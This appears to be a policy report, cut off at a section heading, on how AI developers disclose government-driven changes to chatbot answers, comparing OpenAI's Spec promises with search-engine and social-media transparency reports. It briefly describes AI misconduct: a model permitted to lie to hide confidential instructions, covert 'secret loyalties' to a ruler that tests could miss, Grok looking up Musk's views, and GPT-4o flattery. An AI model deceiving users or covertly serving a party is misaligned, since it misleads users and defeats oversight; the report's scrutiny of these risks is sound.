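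OpenAI's post of 6 February 2026 was much more specific. If legal requirements cause ChatGPT or another first-party consumer product to omit content, OpenAI will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information was removed and why, but will not reveal the content itself. It will also identify any information it adds. In the gay-rights example, the user might see a line explaining that the answer leaves out information about campaigns because a particular law prohibits promoting homosexuality. How useful this is depends on how precisely OpenAI describes the type of information, since the user would learn very little from "content restricted by law".

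The February post also treats the legal exception differently. It says localization cannot change the substance or balance of the facts, and it lists no exception for legal compliance. Taken literally, this rule contradicts the promise of a notice, because leaving out a court case changes the substance of an answer. The most sensible reading is that the exception still applies and users get the notice in return.

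OpenAI does not seem to have moved the notice into the Spec, so the stronger promise appears to be made only in a blog post. OpenAI's release notes for August 2026 mention no change to the red lines, and thezvi found them unchanged in October. If the promise were in the Spec, outsiders could easily notice any weakening of it, because OpenAI publishes a change log for that document.

OpenAI's promise of a notice also has gaps. It covers content omitted because of "legal requirements", so OpenAI could argue that it owed no notice if it restricted an answer after an informal request or before any law required it to. A change of emphasis might not trigger a notice either. If training led the model to put the government's arguments first and its critics' last, no particular information would be missing or added, so there would be nothing to disclose in a notice, though the promise about balance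 would still prohibit the change.

In March 2026, OpenAI added that it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in first-party products like ChatGPT. Without this commitment, OpenAI could override the User-level objectivity rule with a hidden instruction. But the commitment covers only system messages, and only intentional compromises. It does not extend to output filters, the choice of search sources or post-training, which OpenAI reportedly uses to adapt ChatGPT to local markets. The February promise about substance and balance is broader because it applies to any method OpenAI uses.

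OpenAI also argues in the March post that models should depart from objectivity only on explicit instruction, because this keeps the change transparent. However, the change is transparent only to users who can see the instruction.

### Confidential instructions

OpenAI also requires its models to keep some instructions secret, and this requirement has Root authority. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model may tell users basic facts such as its capabilities, but should treat the exact text and full details of system messages as private by default. Unless authorized, it should also avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. OpenAI compares this to a customer-service agent who answers questions using a training manual but does not show it to customers.

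The rule gives users some protection because the model must not quietly apply an instruction that materially changes an answer if doing so would mislead them. In OpenAI's example, a business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By the same logic, a model under a legal restriction should say that it can't discuss part of the subject. The user would then know that something is missing, but not necessarily why.

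This protection does not apply if the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential. A business that deploys the model could mark its own instructions that way, and OpenAI could do the same with a government order that it must keep secret. When a user asks about its instructions, the model should still prefer refusing to answer over lying, but OpenAI allows it to lie if nothing else would protect the secret. Many confidential instructions are harmless, and some have to stay secret because they describe dangerous information that the model must not reveal. But users cannot rely on the model to disclose a restriction that it has been instructed to hide.

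OpenAI could avoid the conflict in ChatGPT by having separate software attach the notice, so the model would not have to reveal anything. That would not help if the law prohibited any mention of the order, and OpenAI has not said what it would do in that case.

### Which products the promises cover

OpenAI's disclosure promises do not cover its business and institutional products, which is probably their biggest limit. OpenAI encourages businesses that use its API, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer principles, but does not require them to. It justifies this by saying that the principles may not make sense everywhere. A company's recipe chatbot, for example, has no need to be objective about politics. OpenAI also says that users can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products.

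The argument is weaker for a chatbot a government offers its citizens. Users would need a reason to suspect that its answers differ from ChatGPT's. They would also need access to ChatGPT, which a school or employer might block.

### The Estonian student pilot

OpenAI's pilot for Estonian students is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so it appears to be an organisational subscription, for which the consumer principles are optional. However, OpenAI stated in its February post that the Spec's rules, including its commitment to transparency about changes, apply wherever it deploys its models. Students and parents could therefore reasonably believe that the promise of notices covers the pilot, although it would also be reasonable for OpenAI to reply that the promise covers only consumer products.

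The local adaptations OpenAI has described sound fairly harmless. Using local teaching methods might mean giving hints instead of answers, and the Spec already includes an example of a mathematics tutor that withholds the solution even when the student demands it. Most people would not call this omission censorship.

History lessons would be a harder test. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet takeover of 1940 was an occupation, which Russia's government denies. The evidence supports the Estonian view, so the objectivity rule doesn't require the chatbot to treat the two views as equal. But a curriculum also determines which subjects get the most attention, so it affects the balance of what a student reads even if every sentence is true. A tester could check OpenAI's promise by asking the Estonian and ordinary versions the same questions and comparing which facts appear. The test accounts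 would need the same age settings, because in December 2025 OpenAI added special rules for users aged 13 to 17.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the pilot's instructions or any such comparison. The February post still seems to be its main public account of how the localized version works.

### The reported version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its localization post, Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a ChatGPT version for the United Arab Emirates. Semafor's article cites both OpenAI and unnamed sources, and its most controversial claims come from the unnamed sources.

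OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the fine-tuned version was for the country's government. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the work would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is second-hand evidence of what the UAE wanted, and it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. Semafor also reported that the parties were still working out the details and that the version "may" have content restrictions.

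OpenAI has commercial reasons to accommodate G42. An investment company that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. G42 is also a partner in a large data-centre project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the first partnership in its OpenAI for Countries programme. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. These ties are not evidence that OpenAI accepted political conditions, but they are a reason to want more than the company's assurance that it did not.

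If the unnamed source is right about the political line, the finished version might still break none of OpenAI's disclosure promises. A version for government use is not a consumer product, so the promises about notices and balance would not clearly apply. The rule against the model having its own agenda would not stop it from serving the monarchy's. The red lines would still apply because they cover all deployments, and the most relevant is the one on manipulation. A chatbot would probably not cross it by helping officials draft statements in the government's preferred terms. It might if it presented those statements to the public as neutral information, but OpenAI has not published a test for deciding.

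OpenAI's promise of a notice does cover the global version of ChatGPT, which Semafor reported would remain available in the UAE, because it is a consumer product. The promise applies whenever ChatGPT omits something because of Emirati law. A tester could check today whether OpenAI keeps it by using accounts inside and outside the country.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the government version is in use. Some customers in the UAE are still restricted to an older model, but that restriction concerns only where OpenAI processes their data, so it is not evidence of political tuning.

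### What other developers have promised

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models. The January 2026 version makes no specific promise about localization, but one of its general rules is stronger than OpenAI's. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can seek help elsewhere, and a deploying business can't override this. Claude should also not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best. In the gay-rights example, these rules would prohibit Claude from deliberately leaving something out without telling the user, both in Anthropic's own products and in those of deploying businesses, though Claude wouldn't have to say which law or government was behind the omission. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could follow different rules.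 Anthropic also publishes the system messages of its own Claude apps, but not those of businesses that build on Claude.

Google publishes policy guidelines for its Gemini app, which list the types of harmful output it tries to avoid. They are much shorter than the Spec and don't include a promise like OpenAI's to put a notice in each answer. For India's 2024 general election, for example, Google announced in a blog post that it was restricting election-related questions, and Gemini answered them with a stock line that it was still learning how to respond. Users who hadn't read the announcement weren't told the real reason.

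Meta's most detailed known rules for its chatbots became public through a leak. In August 2025, Reuters reported on the internal document of more than 200 pages, and Meta confirmed it was genuine. Because Meta had not published the rules, users could not check whether its chatbots followed them.

xAI has disclosed its instructions more fully than its principles. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system message and started to publish Grok's system messages online. This lets anyone look for an instruction about a particular country, but only in that layer. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the system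 message. xAI later explained that the model had searched for the views of the company or Musk in order to align itself with the company.

xAI's products also provide an unusually clear case of an announced country-based restriction. In January 2026, after an international outcry over sexualised images of real people, X announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok in places where such images are illegal. The announcement gave the type of content, the product and the reason. It did not list the countries, so a user whose request failed could not tell whether a local law was responsible. Reuters reported in February that its journalists could still obtain sexualised images of real people from Grok.

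### Can published rules prevent secret loyalties?

There is also a security argument for publishing specifications. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves a particular person, company or government while appearing to serve its users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses this danger and recommends transparency about model specifications as one safeguard.

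If a developer's rules are secret, an executive or a government contact could add one that favours a ruler, and employees who found it might assume it was ordinary policy. Publishing the rules makes this harder. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec may leave out details, but says it is fully consistent with how the company intends its models to behave. A hidden rule favouring a ruler would make that statement false. More people would have to keep the secret, employees would have clear grounds to object, and outside testers could compare the models' behaviour with the published rules.

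Part of this worked in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering and OpenAI admitted that the Spec discouraged such behaviour. The incident eventually led OpenAI to reveal more about how it evaluates its models, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications. But the flattery was accidental and so obvious that ordinary users noticed it. Someone who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would try to make it much harder to notice, perhaps by confining it to questions about one ruler in one language.

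Published rules also can't show what a model has learned. In March 2026, OpenAI released a test suite to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The suite uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so it could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in rare conversations. OpenAI believes the results show real improvement over time, though older models also score slightly worse because they are tested against newer rules. It acknowledges that some of its public commitments, including the one about system messages, go beyond behaviour that anyone can measure directly. A high score would not show that OpenAI is keeping those commitments.

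It is also hard to decide what counts as a breach. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects to reach within about three months, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version. This is a reasonable way to set goals, but it gives a developer an innocent explanation for almost any single failure, though a pattern that always favours the same government would be harder to explain that way.

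The most important limit of publishing a specification is that a model can be loyal to a particular party without breaking the published rules. If the specification lets a business that deploys the model replace its default viewpoint and keep the instructions confidential, a government that deploys it can do both with the developer's knowledge but without the public's. A developer can also apply its specification only to certain models, or stop publishing it. Publication is therefore more useful against an insider who acts without the company's approval than against an arrangement the company has agreed to.

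### The promises compared

| Promise | Products covered | Exceptions | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model has no agenda of its own | All models under the Spec | Agendas supplied through valid instructions | General tests of adherence to the Spec, which could miss rare cases |
| OpenAI: no manipulation or erosion of civic participation | All deployments | None stated | No published test for what crosses the line |
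| OpenAI: localization does not change the substance or balance of facts | First-party consumer products | Legal compliance, explicit in October 2025 and implied in February 2026 | Apparently no published comparison of localized and ordinary answers |
| OpenAI: a notice in each answer of what the law removed and why, and of any added information | First-party consumer products | The removed content itself; possibly informal requests | Apparently no published count of notices |
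| OpenAI: no system messages that intentionally compromise objectivity | First-party products | Unintended effects; other methods, such as post-training | Outsiders would need the system messages |
| Anthropic: Claude tells users what it can't help with | General-access Claude models, including in other businesses' products | The reason can stay secret | Outsiders can test refusals, but omissions are harder to detect |
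| xAI: publication of Grok's system messages | Grok | Training and output filters | The published text, which did not explain the searches for Musk's views |
| X and xAI: certain images blocked where they are illegal | Grok on X | Countries not named | Reuters still obtained sexualised images after the announcement |

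## How did search engines and social media report government censorship?

Search engines and social networks have disclosed government censorship mainly by putting notices on restricted pages, publishing counts of government requests and sending copies of the requests to a public archive. These methods work reasonably well when an official asks a company to remove a particular page or post, but badly when the pressure is informal, when a company acts under its own worldwide rules, or when it builds a product that differs by country from the start.

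### Google's notices in China

OpenAI's promise of a notice in each restricted answer has a precedent in Google.cn, the censored search engine that Google opened in China in January 2006. When Google withheld results, it added a line at the bottom of the page. Radio Free Asia's *Google Follows Chinese Rules* (2006) reported that the line cited local laws and regulations and said that "some of your search results will not be shown". The next month, Google told a US congressional hearing that this disclosure was one of the features that distinguished its service in China.

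The notice mattered because the filter left no other trace. *Google.cn Filtering* (nart, 2006) reported that Google removed whole sites, including BBC News and Human Rights Watch, as if they had never existed. A user who saw the notice knew that something was missing, but not which sites had been removed or which law or official was responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* pointed out this lack of detail. It also found that Microsoft's MSN, which was then testing a Chinese search engine, told users about censorship only in some cases.

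In Global Voices' *Google.cn in China* (2006), the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon went further, proposing that Google publish its block list and name the laws, regulations and procedures that required it to block each word or address. Outsiders could then have checked whether Google was blocking more than it was legally required to. The list would also have shown people which websites were banned, so the Chinese authorities would probably not have welcomed it. Google does not appear to have published such a list.

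eWeek's *Google, China Dispute Revives Global Online Freedom Act* reported that Google said in January 2010 it would stop censoring Google.cn, after cyber-attacks aimed at the email accounts of human rights activists. Google soon redirected users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. In 2012 it began warning people in mainland China when particular characters in their search were likely to break the connection, but it dropped the feature within months.

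### A proposed law and a voluntary alternative

US congressman Chris Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act in February 2006. A House committee approved a later version, the *Global Online Freedom Act of 2007*, which had separate sections on transparency about search filtering and about internet censorship. It would have required American search companies to give a new State Department office the terms they used to filter results for governments that the United States had designated as restricting the internet. The bill relied more on confidential reports to officials than on notices to users. Supporters tried again several times, including with the *Global Online Freedom Act of 2013*, but Congress never passed it.

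In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo joined human rights groups, investors and academics in founding the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary scheme. Under its principles and guidelines on free expression, members should ask governments to put demands to restrict content in writing, stating the legal basis and the name of the authority. Members should interpret these demands narrowly and consider challenging those that seem unlawful. When they block something because of a government restriction, they should tell users clearly, prominently and promptly why they blocked it and on whose authority, unless the law forbids this.

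Google's notice in China would have met only part of that standard, since it named no authority. GNI also has independent assessors review its members, but the public sees little of what they find. The principles mainly concern process, so a company can restrict a lot of lawful political speech and remain a member if it handles government demands properly.

### Google's public count

In April 2010, Google (2010) launched a tool that showed how many requests it received from government agencies for user data or content removal. The first figures covered July to December 2009, and Google promised to update them every six months. Its stated reason was that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship." The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010) reported that the first release showed 123 removal requests from the United States, and that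 Google had complied with 80.5% of them.

Google showed a question mark instead of a figure for China, whose censorship had started the debate, because Chinese officials treat censorship demands as state secrets. The OpenNet Initiative, an academic project on internet filtering, welcomed Google's tool as a bold step in *Google Censorship Disclosure Helps Quantify a Troubling Trend* (2010), but added that its effect on free expression would depend on how companies answered government requests.

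Google's *Government requests to remove content* lists 950 requests in the first half of 2011 and 40,239 in the first half of 2024. Some of the increase presumably reflects the growth of Google's services, so the increase is a poor measure of how much more censorious governments have become.

### Withholding by country

Until January 2012, Twitter could only remove tweets worldwide. It then gained the ability to withhold a tweet in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. Twitter (2012) promised to mark withheld tweets clearly, to try to tell the affected user, and to publish the demands on a website called Chilling Effects.

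Twitter first used the policy in October 2012, when it blocked a neo-Nazi account at the request of German authorities (Moran, 2012, *Mind Your Tweets*). People in Germany saw a label in place of the account, while people elsewhere could still read it. This kind of regional variation is easy to see because the label marks where something is missing and names the country, and the content remains available abroad for comparison.

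Country-level withholding limits a censorship law's reach to the country that passed it, but it also makes compliance easier. A company has a strong reason to refuse to delete a post worldwide for one government, and less reason to refuse if users elsewhere never notice. Google also limits many of its legal removals by country. In one of its published examples, it received three French court orders about the broadcasting rights to sports matches and delisted 78 links in France only.

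### Lumen: the demands themselves

Chilling Effects, renamed Lumen in 2015, is a database of removal demands. Lawyers and academics started it in 2002, and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center hosts it. Companies can choose to send it copies of the demands they receive. Google says it sends copies of certain legal notices, partly to be accountable for abuse and fraud in its moderation.

A Lumen entry normally shows who complained and what about, which a count cannot. Lumen automatically redacts some information, and for copyright notices it generally shows the public only the domain of each web address. Journalists and researchers can apply for fuller access. Lumen argues that a notice would be meaningless for research and would reveal nothing about misuse if it omitted the location of the material and the identity of the complainant.

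Researchers have used Lumen to find such misuse. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield concluded that nearly 30% of the copyright demands they examined, all sent to Google's search engine, were of questionable validity. A count of those demands in a transparency report would not have shown which ones were questionable.

### HTTP 451: a code for legal blocks

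When a browser asks for a web page, the server replies with a status code, such as 404 for a page it cannot find. In 2012 the programmer Tim Bray proposed the code 451 for pages unavailable because of a legal demand. The number refers to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, approved the code in December 2015.

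Under the standard, the page should state who made the demand, which law applies, and which people and material the demand covers. The server can also identify who is carrying out the block, which might be an internet provider rather than the website. Because software can read the code, a researcher can scan thousands of sites from several countries and count the legal blocks without waiting for a company to report them.

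A server returns 451 only if its operator chooses to. An operator under a secrecy order, or one that wants to avoid attention, can return an ordinary 404 instead, which makes the censored page look like a missing one. Operators can also use 451 when no authority has demanded a block. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, some American newspapers turned away all European readers with a 451 page to avoid the cost and risk of complying with the law. The code therefore made a form of anticipatory compliance look like a response to a legal demand.

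### A Google report taken apart

Google's figures for India show what a modern removal report contains. Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the main numbers for January to June 2026.

| Part of the report | India, January–June 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,006 | How often officials and courts asked |
| Items | 65,091 | How many links, videos and other pieces of content they named |
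| Requesting body | Police 2,870 requests; courts 695; others 441 | Who asked |
| Reason | Defamation in 2,130 requests | The type of complaint, as Google classified it |
| Product | YouTube in 3,399 requests | Where the material was |
| Action: removed under local law | 19,883 items | What Google took down because of the law |
| Action: removed under Google's policies | 1,415 items | What Google's own rules prohibited anyway |
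| Action: none | 19,402 items | What Google left up |
| Action: not enough information | 17,473 items | What Google could not assess |

The number of requests measures how often the authorities turned to Google. India made the third most requests in the world, after Russia and South Korea, and 61% more than in the previous six months. The number of items measures how much material the authorities wanted Google to act on. The average Indian request named about 16 items, but a request can name one video or thousands of links. The two totals can move in opposite directions, so accurate headlines about each could give opposite impressions. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, requests to Google worldwide fell by a third, from 60,159 to 40,239, while items rose by a tenth, from 551,280 to 604,741.

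The compliance rate is meant to measure how often the company agreed to remove content, but it depends heavily on how it is calculated. Google removed 21,298 of India's 65,091 items for legal or policy reasons, which is 33%. The rate is 31% if only legal removals count, and 45% if the calculation leaves out items that Google had too little information to assess. The published outcomes also leave 6,918 items unaccounted for. These presumably fall into Google's remaining categories, which are items it couldn't find and items it had already removed. In *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, Kieran Maynard, who spent ten years as a main author of the report's section on Greater China, counts content already gone as removed. His method would give a rate of up to 43%.

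Companies also differ in whether they calculate the compliance rate from requests or from items. Google switched from requests to items in 2019, so its rates before and after the change aren't comparable. Yahoo's *Government Removal Requests* defines its rate as the percentage of requests that led to the removal of some content. Under that definition, a request naming 100 pages counts as full compliance even if Yahoo removed only one. But Yahoo's table gives India a rate of 86% from three requests, which is impossible under that definition. Removing six of the seven items in those requests would give 86%, so Yahoo seems to have counted items instead.

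These figures don't measure how many people lost access to something or how much it mattered to them. A video with ten million views and an abandoned blog post each count as one item.

### What counts as a government request?

Google's count of content removal requests includes more than government censorship. According to Google's *What is a content removal request?*, it also covers court orders against third parties, which do not name Google, and complaints that politicians and other officials make on their own behalf. One published example from Australia consists of 15 requests from a law firm that sent court orders about copyright infringement, which few people would call government censorship. Some of the court orders Google receives are forgeries.

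Google's staff also choose the category for each request, and governments sometimes dispute the choice. Bangladesh sent 279 requests in the first half of 2025, and Google classified 181 of them as "government criticism". According to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025), the government replied that it had asked Google to remove news, commentary or posts only if they involved misinformation, propaganda or defamation, and complained that Google had no category for these. Google's label could be fair, since officials often describe criticism as propaganda, but readers cannot judge without seeing the posts.

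In other cases, the categories don't show why a government wanted content removed. Russia asked Google to remove 547,000 items in the first half of 2026, and nearly 486,000 of them were categorised as "other", according to UA.News' *Russian authorities set a 15-year record for the number of demands*, which relied on Russian media reports. Only 32 items were categorised as criticism of the government. Someone looking for political censorship in these categories could easily conclude that Russia had almost stopped requesting it.

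### What the Santa Clara Principles ask for

Civil-liberties groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 to set minimum standards for content moderation, and expanded them in 2021. The original version asked companies to publish how much content they remove and under which rules, notify each affected user, and offer a meaningful chance to appeal. Large companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter endorsed it.

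The 2021 version calls for much more detail about government requests. For each request, a company should report which state body made it, whether that body was a court or another kind of authority, and which legal provision or company rule was allegedly breached. It should also report how many requests it acted on because of the law and how many because of its own rules. Users should know when a state was involved in a decision about their content.

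Google's figures for India cover part of this list. They show the type of body making the requests and a general reason, such as defamation, but not the specific police force or section of a statute. In 2006, MacKinnon asked Google to name the laws, which a report based on broad categories still doesn't do.

### What the reports have achieved

The clearest achievement of this reporting is that journalists and researchers can check companies' claims about free speech. In 2023 the news site Rest of World used Lumen to examine Twitter's conduct after Elon Musk, who had promised more free speech, bought the company. *Elon Musk's Twitter is helping governments shut their citizens up* (2023), the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the investigation, reports a surge in demands. According to the Washington Times (2023), Twitter complied fully with 808 of 971 government requests, some of which sought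 information about users, and partly with another 154.

States also differ in the kinds of speech they try to have removed. In *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data*, Maynard observes that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the requests that cite defamation, while requests about criticism of the government are distributed very differently. A large number of requests is not necessarily evidence of repression, because democracies with busy courts also produce many.

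In a 2017 article in *Business & Society*, Christopher Parsons studied telecommunications companies' voluntary reports on demands for customer data and found them only partly effective. Companies improved their reports over time, but governments did not necessarily reveal more about their own activities.

### What the counts leave out

Secrecy orders leave the most obvious gap in this reporting. Google has a category for "suppression orders", in which a court forbids discussing an order and sometimes mentioning that it exists. India's rules on blocking websites also require requests and the action taken on them to be kept confidential. A company may be able to publish a total in such cases, but the public cannot see what it includes.

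Informal pressure is harder to count because it may not look like a government request. Yahoo says that if an official reports a post through the ordinary abuse-reporting button, it cannot identify the sender and leaves the report out of its statistics. Officials can also complain by telephone or in a meeting. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee in 2024 that senior US officials had repeatedly pressed Meta during the pandemic to remove some posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. There may be no single item to count in such a case, especially if the company responds by changing a policy.

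A removal requested by a government can also go unreported if the company justifies it under its own rules. In 2022 the Oversight Board decided a case in which London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to review a song in the drill genre, a type of rap that the police associated with gang violence. The police did not allege that the song broke the law. Meta removed it from Instagram worldwide under its policy on violence, so the case would not have appeared in a report on restrictions under local law. The Board obtained police figures through a freedom-of-information request. In one year the force had made 286 requests about drill music to social media and streaming companies, and 255 had led to removals.

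Twitter's reports once had a similar gap. They included legal requests that led it to withhold content in a country and requests on which it took no action, but omitted requests that led it to remove content under its terms of service. Twitter later added the omitted requests. The legal scholar Danielle Citron calls a broader version of this problem "censorship creep". European governments pressed platforms to tighten their rules on hateful and extremist speech. Because those rules apply everywhere, the governments' preferences could spread to countries whose laws protect the speech, without any local request.

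Automatic compliance raises a different problem because it leaves no compliance rate to calculate. Yandex's *Transparency Report* states that the Russian search engine removes links as soon as the sites appear in the state's register of banned websites, which came to 728,396 links in the second half of 2025. The figure is probably exact, but Yandex made no decision about any individual link. The number of demands also doesn't show what users can still access. Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship* found that Apple removed from its Russian store at least 98 apps that help users evade internet blocks in 2024 and 2025, whereas Google resisted more than 200 Russian requests to remove such apps and kept most of them.

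The same company can report very different numbers under different definitions. Google's *EU DSA Report*, which European law requires, lists no removal orders that met the law's definition in the second half of 2024. Other requests from European authorities appear in Google's voluntary report, and the company warns that the two reports may not be comparable.

### X, Google and Meta up to 2026

Twitter shows how quickly a voluntary practice can stop. It sent its last notices to Lumen in mid-April 2023, less than two weeks before the Rest of World investigation appeared. According to Techdirt, Lumen said that Twitter was reviewing its data-sharing policy. Twitter had also stopped publishing its regular reports. In September 2024 the company, by then called X, published its first full report since the one covering the second half of 2021. Quartz noted that X had acted on 71% of legal removal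 requests in the first half of 2024, compared with roughly 30% in the years before 2021. In April 2025, X's *Removal Requests* (2022) page still showed the old report, which listed 47,572 legal demands about 198,931 accounts.

X has since gone further than its competitors by telling users when governments restrict their posts. In August 2026 it introduced a monthly file called "Under the Hood", which lists labels that may have reduced the visibility of a user's posts. It added government restrictions in September. According to Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications*, the file now identifies each post that X withheld in a country because of a legal request, and names the country. It also shows whether a filter required by a government lowered a post's ranking. This is an advance because transparency reports rarely give more detail than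 national totals. But the file is available only to accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month, and it doesn't inform the people who were prevented from seeing a post.

In August, Musk had promised that X would show the requesting agency and the legal grounds where available, according to Free Press Journal's *X Will Publicly Display Government Content Takedown Requests* (2026). The coverage of the September version mentions the country but not the agency or the legal grounds.

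X has also published code that ranks posts for the "For You" feed, in which Clubic found a filter for Brazil's 2026 election. The filter hides posts by accounts reported to Brazil's electoral court unless the user already follows them. A removal report would miss this restriction because the posts stay online, though their audience could shrink dramatically.

Google still publishes figures on government requests every six months, and those for the first half of 2026 were available by November. Its separate report on copyright removals has been less reliable. Van der Sar found in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that the public page had not changed since early May 2026, although Google continued to update the data behind it.

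Meta publishes the number of items that it restricts in each country because of local law, which is closer to what users experience than a count of requests. But it does not publish the number of requests that it refused, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it complies. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it would switch from quarterly to six-monthly reports to match the timing of the reports that the European Union requires. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) included local-law restrictions for the second half of 2025 but postponed the figures on government requests for user data by half a year.

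### Maps that change with the viewer

Online maps are probably the oldest familiar product that gives people in different countries different answers to the same factual question. On Google Maps, users in India have seen all of Kashmir inside India's borders, while users in most other countries have seen dashed lines marking a dispute. In February 2025, after President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Google began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else.

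A count of removal requests could capture a small part of how Google's maps differ between countries. Google has a "geographical dispute" category for requests about borders and the names of islands, seas and other features, so a letter from an Indian ministry about a particular map would add one request to India's total. But India makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that departs from the official one, and Google can follow that law without receiving a letter. Once Google shows the official border in India, it has nothing left to remove, so the count can stay at zero for years while every user in India sees a different border from users in Canada.

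Users also cannot tell from the map that people in other countries see a different version. A withheld tweet leaves a label and a censored search page can carry a notice, but each version of the map looks complete, as does a chatbot's fluent answer that leaves out the court case. Google announced the change to the Gulf's name in advance, but that informed people about only one well-known case. A fuller disclosure would list every disputed border and name, with the version shown in each country and the law or policy behind it.

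Researchers have had to build such lists from outside the companies. *MapWatch* (Soeller et al., 2016) repeatedly downloaded the image tiles that make up Google's and Bing's maps, in the versions for different countries. Paid online workers then examined the tiles that differed and picked out those with different borders. The system detected one border change while Google was still rolling it out.

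## What would a transparency report for an AI model contain?

A transparency report for an AI model would list what governments asked the developer to change, which restrictions are in force, and how much each one alters the answers people get. No major developer appears to publish one. Google's reports on removed videos and search results are a useful starting point, but their main figure, the number of items removed, means little for a chatbot.

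### Why a removal count does not transfer

A removal request normally concerns content that already exists. In July 2025, according to Reuters, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts on X after the chatbot had insulted President Erdoğan. X could withhold those posts in Turkey and count them, because each had its own address. If Grok had written the same insults in a private chat, X would have had no post to withhold. To stop Grok from writing new insults, xAI would have had to change the model or the software around it, and removal reports have no category for such changes.

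Counting requests would not show how much a model had changed, since one request can affect a million conversations or none. A developer might satisfy 20 requests with one line in a system message, or change the training, the system message and a filter in response to a single broad request.

Restrictions can also outlast the orders that required them. When a court lifts an order against a post, the platform can make the post visible again, but a developer that used post-training to comply may have to retrain the model, and smaller models derived from it could keep the old restriction. Users may therefore not get full answers again until months after the order ends.

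Sometimes it is unclear whether there was a request. In February 2024, a user in India asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A government minister said on social media that the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. The minister had not sent Google a list of items to remove, so Google could reasonably have left the episode out of its removal count. A competitor that saw the dispute and quietly made its own chatbot avoid questions about Modi would have had no request to count.

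A better unit for the report is the restriction, meaning any limit that a developer applies because of a law, a government request or fear of a government's reaction. The report would still need to list requests separately, because a request that the developer refused produces no restriction. Tests would be needed to measure how large each restriction is.

### What the Oversight Board asked for

In its July 2026 study, the Oversight Board called on AI companies to disclose and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model's output. It wants the disclosures to cover training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), review before release and use after release.

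Including the early stages is the biggest departure from removal reports. Some governments now test models before release, and an official tester might ask for stronger safeguards against advice on biological weapons. That would be a government request to change a model's answers, although few people would call it censorship. If a report listed only objectionable requests, the developer would have to decide which requests counted. It would be safer to list all requests and state the subject of each.

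The Board also wants companies to publish policies for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. It relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should seek ways to honour human rights when local requirements conflict with them. A developer could use a filter that applies only where the law does, much as a platform withholds a post in one country, instead of training the restriction into a model that people use everywhere. If it published this policy, users in a country without that law, such as Canada, would have evidence of a breach if they started getting the same refusals.

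In its summary, the Board recommends a clear notice whenever a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer. In its conclusion, it mentions only legal restrictions. Under both versions, the notice would identify the jurisdiction and the restriction. The broader version goes well beyond what OpenAI has promised, but it would be very hard to get companies to follow it. A developer that softened its answers after a phone call from a minister would have to tell every affected user about the call. Companies are probably more likely to disclose informal pressure in a periodic report.

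The Board also asks companies to find, report and correct restrictive norms that their models learned unintentionally. A list of government requests would not reveal these norms, so the report also needs test results. Finally, companies should give the businesses and governments that build on their models an explanation of their approach, for example in model cards, which describe a model and its tests. This would extend disclosure to the institutional products that OpenAI's consumer promises do not cover.

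The recommendations have little force. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but the Board has no authority over the other five developers in its study. It also did not specify a format or a minimum amount of detail, so a company could claim to comply by publishing a few paragraphs a year.

### Three other approaches

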